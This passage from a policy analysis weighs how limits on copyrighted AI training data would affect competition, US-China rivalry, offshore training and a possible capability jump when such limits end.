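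New companies could avoid much of this handicap by starting from an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. That would help competition but shorten any delay in capabilities, since everybody would be building on models trained on the text the limit was supposed to remove. Deleting datasets but keeping existing models has a similar flaw, because those models could write out much of what they had learned.

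A legislature could let companies keep selling their old models but forbid training them further. The rule would be hard to enforce outside the largest companies, because fine-tuning needs little compute.

### Would it help the richest companies?

A licence requirement would probably favour rich companies. The eight licence deals with reported prices together cost about $210 million a year. That is about 0.5% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure, but more than 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends $500 million a year. Publishers could charge small companies less, and some surely would, but a start-up would still have to spend time negotiating hundreds of contracts.

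Rich companies might also pay to keep text away from their rivals. Dagher reports that RL environments sold to a single buyer cost four to five times as much as those sold to several. If publishers began selling exclusive licences, a start-up might be unable to license the medical journals it needed, however much it offered to pay.

A rule that allowed only open-licence text would be fairer, because everyone could use the same collections for free. The richest companies would still have an advantage, since the best methods for learning from scarce text use a lot of extra compute.

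An opt-in rule for user data would harm small companies less than one might expect. If 2 percent of a start-up's 300,000 users agreed and each had five conversations a week, it would collect 30,000 conversations a week, more than twice the 14,000 that were enough to improve a model in the WildChat experiment. A company with more users would still learn more about rare requests, but it already has that advantage.

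### Would China take the lead?

In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American companies lost fair use. The Justice Department made a similar argument in the New York Times case. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is still serious, because a limit that slowed only American companies might let a Chinese company build the most dangerous models first.

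Whether American companies would stay ahead under a limit depends on the size of their lead, which AI Futures Project puts at about 4 to 8 months. A limit that left 1.5 trillion tokens would delay them by 1 to 3 months, so they would probably stay ahead. With only the Common Pile's 0.46 trillion tokens, the delay would be 5 to 11 months and the lead could easily disappear. With 0.15 trillion, the lead would almost certainly disappear if Chinese companies kept up their present pace.

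A strong American limit might also slow Chinese laboratories, because they depend heavily on American work. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, since much of its progress comes from training on American models' answers and using American algorithms. Dagher cites reports that China's six top laboratories spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. He also says that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, visited the leading Chinese laboratories and found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. Dagher wants to restrict these sales, so he has a reason to stress how much China needs them. The Chinese model Kimi K3 still came close to the best American models this year.

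Chinese developers depend on the United States for expert-made tasks and model answers, not for ordinary web text. Qwen3's developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens without needing permission from any American publisher. An American limit on scraped works would therefore weaken American pretraining, while American vendors would keep selling to China.

Dagher proposes to stop those sales by extending a Justice Department programme that restricts the sale of Americans' personal data. Vendors couldn't sell to listed Chinese AI developers, and they would have to find out who owned any other customer and what it planned to train. This looks enforceable, because four American companies reportedly hold over 75 percent of the market and they have only a handful of customers. The proposal wouldn't cover publicly available datasets. So a government can most easily control custom-made data, which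 a copyright limit hardly affects.

Other countries could respond in kind. According to Dagher, China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted companies about restricting the transfer of their training data abroad. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, finds that policies designed to favour a country's own AI industry tend to help countries that already have the largest technology firms. She also warns that such policies may break trade rules and reduce trust between governments, which would make it harder to agree on a common limit.

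American companies could also avoid a domestic limit by training in Japan, where the law lets them use nearly all of their training text. The United States could try to prevent this by applying the limit to every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained, as the EU has tried to do with its opt-out. That would work against a company selling access to its own model, but not against someone who downloads an open-weight one.

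### What happens when the limit ends?

An overhang is unused progress that builds up behind a restriction and can cause a sudden jump when the restriction ends. Under a data limit, companies would keep buying chips and improving algorithms. If they then got their text back, they could use it with all the new chips and algorithms at once. AI Futures Project has a similar worry about pauses in AI development, and describes compute that companies can't use for capabilities as "dry tinder".

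Suppose a limit keeps usable text at 1.5 trillion tokens for two years while compute grows fivefold a year. After those two years, the restricted developer is 7 to 16 months behind where it would have been. If a court then lifts the limit and the developer has kept its old text, it can make up most of that delay in one training run, which might take only a few months. Safety researchers and governments would have less time to react to the new model than if progress had been steady.

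The developer could even end up ahead of where it would have been without the limit, because it would have spent two years learning to use text more efficiently. Kim and colleagues estimated that better methods could make a small amount of text as useful as about five times as much text. If that held for a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the gain under the scaling formula would equal about 2.6 times more compute, or four to seven months of progress. This is probably too high, since the estimate assumes unlimited compute and nobody has shown that the methods work with so much text. Unrestricted developers might also have discovered some of the same methods.

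A large jump is plausible only if the limit is harsh, lasts for years and ends suddenly, and if developers still have their text or can quickly collect it again. A court ruling would be more likely to cause one than a licence requirement, because an appeals court can reverse a ruling in a day, while companies would gradually buy more text under a licence requirement.

A legislature could lift a limit in stages, but it would have to release the first trillion or so tokens especially slowly, because nearly all of the jump in effective compute would come from them. Going from 0.15 to 0.46 trillion tokens cuts the compute lost from a factor of 29 to 4.2, which is like getting seven times more compute. Going from 1.5 trillion back to 20 trillion is like getting only 1.4 times more.
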